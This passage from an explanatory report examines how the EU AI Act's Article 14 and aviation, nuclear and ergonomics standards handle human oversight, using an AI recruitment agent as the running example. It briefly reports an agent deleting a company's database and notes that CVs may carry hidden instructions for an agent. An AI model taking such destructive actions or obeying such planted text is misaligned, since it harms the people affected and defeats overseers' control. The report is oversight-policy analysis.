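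## What laws and technical standards require of the operator's interface

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that crews can use the flight deck. Most software designers have no comparable duty, but the EU's AI Act will give one to some of them. Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

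Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common types of agent by the laws they trigger, and classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that writes and deploys code. Article 14 therefore probably would not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and probably would not cover an ordinary request to remove expired customer records.

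### The five points of Article 14

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things the design must let an overseer do. The table applies them to a program that ranks 400 job applicants and recommends 40 for interview. The interface features are only examples, because the Act prescribes no design beyond a stop button "or a similar procedure".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the interface could provide | What the text leaves open |
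|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning beside any CV that the program could read only in part | How much the overseer has to understand |
| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The CV first and the ranking second, so that the recruiter forms a view before seeing the program's | Whether awareness has to change what the overseer does |
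| (c) Interpret the output correctly | What a score of 72 means, with the passages in the CV that produced it | How faithful the explanation has to be |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control that moves a rejected applicant to the interview list | Whether "reverse" includes the effects of an output that someone has already acted on |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button that also holds any e-mails waiting to go out | How quickly it has to work, and what counts as safe |

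Point (b) is the hardest to turn into an interface. A warning on the screen that the program makes mistakes may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew their computer aid could be wrong and still often followed its bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. If an employer gives one recruiter four hours to check 400 applications, the recruiter has 36 seconds for each and will probably follow the ranking, whatever else the screen shows.

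Point (e) also becomes difficult to apply once the program has started to act. Suppose it has sent 150 of the 360 rejection e-mails when the recruiter presses stop. Holding the other 210 is easy, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether this counts as a safe state for the 150 people who have already received theirs.

All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues take this to mean that whether a person must approve an action beforehand depends on the risks that remain after other safeguards. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control. Even this rule doesn't set a minimum for how many false matches they must catch.

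### Dates, guidance and draft standards

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment programs, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

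AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14. It refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024, so providers need to check any dates in it, but its interpretation of the article should still be useful.

A European standard may eventually matter more to designers than the article, because authorities presume that providers who follow a standard formally recognised by the EU meet the corresponding legal requirement. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish it by the end of the year. An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, offers guidance without setting requirements. Nannini and colleagues object that it assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, an assumption that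 doesn't fit several agents passing work to one another.

The EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026. Spain's data protection authority published some that February, under privacy law that already applies. Nannini and colleagues report that the authority adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should not process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect individuals all without human oversight. A recruitment agent could easily do all three, because it reads CVs that may contain hidden instructions, handles personal details and sends rejections. This rule is easier to apply than "appropriate and proportionate", but it doesn't specify what the person overseeing the agent should see.

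### Rules for aircraft, reactors and software in general

The American airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1302, adopted in 2013 and published in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is for. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. The rule does not cover errors of skill in flying by hand, or reckless or malicious acts. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, is nearly the same and assumes that the crew acts in good faith.

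The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives the details. It is guidance, and manufacturers may use another approach if the agency approves it. Several passages address problems from the accidents described earlier. When crews need to know a system's actual state, showing the position of a switch is not enough. The lamp at Three Mile Island also failed to show the actual state. Automation must inform the crew when it nears its operating limit, which the China Airlines 747's autopilot did not do. The guidance also lists the choice between vertical speed and flight path angle as an example of something pilots must clearly understand. That choice may have confused the crew near Strasbourg.

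The FAA also warns against too many protections, because crews may work around any that become a nuisance, as nurses do when they bypass an infusion pump's drug library.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) to review control rooms. The criteria are specific but are not legal requirements, and reviewers may accept a design that departs from them. Under one criterion, displays should show both the automation and the equipment it controls, so that operators can tell, for example, when a pump is keeping a tank full despite a leak. Under another, undo should be consistently available if it is provided at all.

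The NRC guidelines raise the same doubts about confirmations as Raskin, and recommend that a confirmation draw attention to the goal of the action as well as the action itself. For the 400 customer records, the interface would display "Remove customers whose contracts have ended?" and show that 37 of the selected customers have current contracts.

The general standard ISO 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), is the least demanding. Companies follow it voluntarily, though a buyer can write it into a contract. It sets out seven principles, including "controllability" and "use error robustness", but does not cover the specifics of safety-critical systems or AI features. It uses the term "use error" rather than "user error" or "human error" to avoid implying that the user is responsible. ISO confirmed the standard without changes in 2025.

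| | 14 CFR 25.1302 and its guidance | NUREG-0700 | ISO 9241-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding rule, optional guidance | Criteria for the regulator's reviewers | Voluntary |
| Feedback | Show the actual state if it differs from the commanded one | Notify operators before an automatic mode change and again when it happens | Clearly indicate processing status |
| Error | Guard switches whose effect the crew can't reverse in flight | Show which action a lockout blocks and what triggered it | Help users avoid errors, and tolerate those they make |
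| Reversal | Provide controls that restore the original state or reach a safe one, and that crews can use in time | Where practical, delay destroying stored data until the operator gives a separate command | Help users recover from errors |

Article 14 covers far more kinds of system than the aviation rule but gives designers less guidance. An aircraft manufacturer has to agree with the FAA on how it will demonstrate compliance, whereas providers of most high-risk AI systems will assess their own systems. Outside review does not guarantee a safe design, since the FAA certified the 737 MAX, but it means that someone other than the designer has asked for evidence.

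### Do oversight duties protect anyone?

Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency that would struggle to defend an algorithm can point to the official who checks it. Anthropic's study of approval prompts fits this argument, although it concerned coding and Green was writing about government decisions. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a public review decides whether they may adopt the algorithm.

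In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that operators can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Three Mile Island is one of the cases. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning by the legal scholar Fink that an overseer under Article 14 could become a "liability sponge".

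Regulators can reasonably reply that Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. A provider therefore can't lawfully use human oversight as a substitute for an accurate system. The Act also gives providers and deployers duties of their own, so responsibility for a misleading screen or an impossible workload need not fall on the recruiter alone. Without oversight of the ranking, a wrongly rejected applicant would have even less chance of a correction.

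These requirements answer Elish's concern better than Green's. Clear duties for designers make it harder to blame an operator for everything, and the FAA's guidance goes further by assuming that even well-trained, rested crews using good equipment will make errors. But overseers who can't catch a system's errors may still convince the public that somebody is checking. The only way to meet Green's objection is to test the oversight before relying on it.

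### Agents whose actions cannot be undone

Article 14 mentions neither agents nor irreversible actions. Its right to "reverse the output" makes sense for a ranking, which a recruiter can change before anyone else sees it. If an agent also e-mails the rejections, the output is an action in Waghmare and Sufi's irreversible class.

Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider would then have to require confirmation before high-impact actions, offer undo where technically feasible, and let the deployer adjust limits on the agent's autonomy. They also want limits enforced outside the model, which Summer Yue's inbox lacked. For example, the recruitment agent could have permission to draft e-mails but not to send them.

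Nannini and colleagues propose that the agent continue with any work that doesn't depend on the action being held for approval. It could schedule interviews for the 40 recommended applicants while the 360 rejections wait. If its agents keep stalling, a company will be tempted to reduce the oversight.

But a recruiter who has to approve 360 rejections one at a time will probably stop reading them. Nannini and colleagues suggest closer oversight of decisions near a threshold, so the recruiter might carefully study the 30 applicants just below the cut-off. That would miss an applicant ranked near the bottom because the program misread their CV. The recruiter should also see a random sample of the other rejections, along with every CV the program had trouble reading.

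The law provides much less protection against agents that aren't high-risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require them to be secure, but Nannini and colleagues find that it can't require them to avoid harming people in normal operation, and that no other law does so in advance. A small company that gives a coding agent access to its live database has to arrange its own safeguards or get them from its suppliers by contract.

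### What proof a regulator could demand

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, and that tests of compliance are likely to be complex. Regulators can't adopt a pass mark from aviation either, because the FAA acknowledges in its guidance that no validated method reliably predicts the probability of crew errors, and it considers it infeasible to set criteria for error frequency in its evaluations.

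Aviation does offer a useful approach to evidence. For a novel way of managing displays, the FAA doesn't accept analysis alone and expects simulation or flight tests of typical operations. It also warns that a test in which nobody makes an error may only show that the scenarios were too simple. An AI system that handles thousands of similar cases has an advantage over an airliner here, because researchers can collect enough errors to measure a rate. A regulator could ask a provider for:

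- the share of planted errors that overseers caught during ordinary work, with the share of correct outputs they wrongly rejected;
- the time from pressing stop to the agent's last effect on the outside world, and a record of what it left half done;
- the results of rehearsals in which the usual operators, without help from the designers, tried to reverse the agent's actions;
- the time overseers had for each case in the test and have in real use.

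The last item prevents a provider from testing its program with recruiters who have ten minutes for each application and then selling it to employers who allow 36 seconds.

The planted errors could support a simple pass mark. If a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that overseers catch more than 80 percent of errors, the overseers would have to catch at least 87 out of 100 planted errors. Overseers who actually catch 90 percent would pass about 88 percent of the time, so the test would be demanding but fair. With one planted error in every 100 applications, the test would need 10,000 applications. A provider could reach that number by pooling applications from several customers, but a small employer could not reach it alone. The researchers would have to remove the planted errors before they affected a real applicant.

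The regulator should also decide in advance what happens if overseers fail the test. The experiments on approval and over-reliance give little reason to expect that more training, the easy remedy, would be enough. It would be safer to remove the agent's permission to take the actions that overseers couldn't check, and to restore it only after a better interface had passed the same test. If no interface passes, the provider would have to show that the system is safe enough without relying on the overseer, or keep it off the market.
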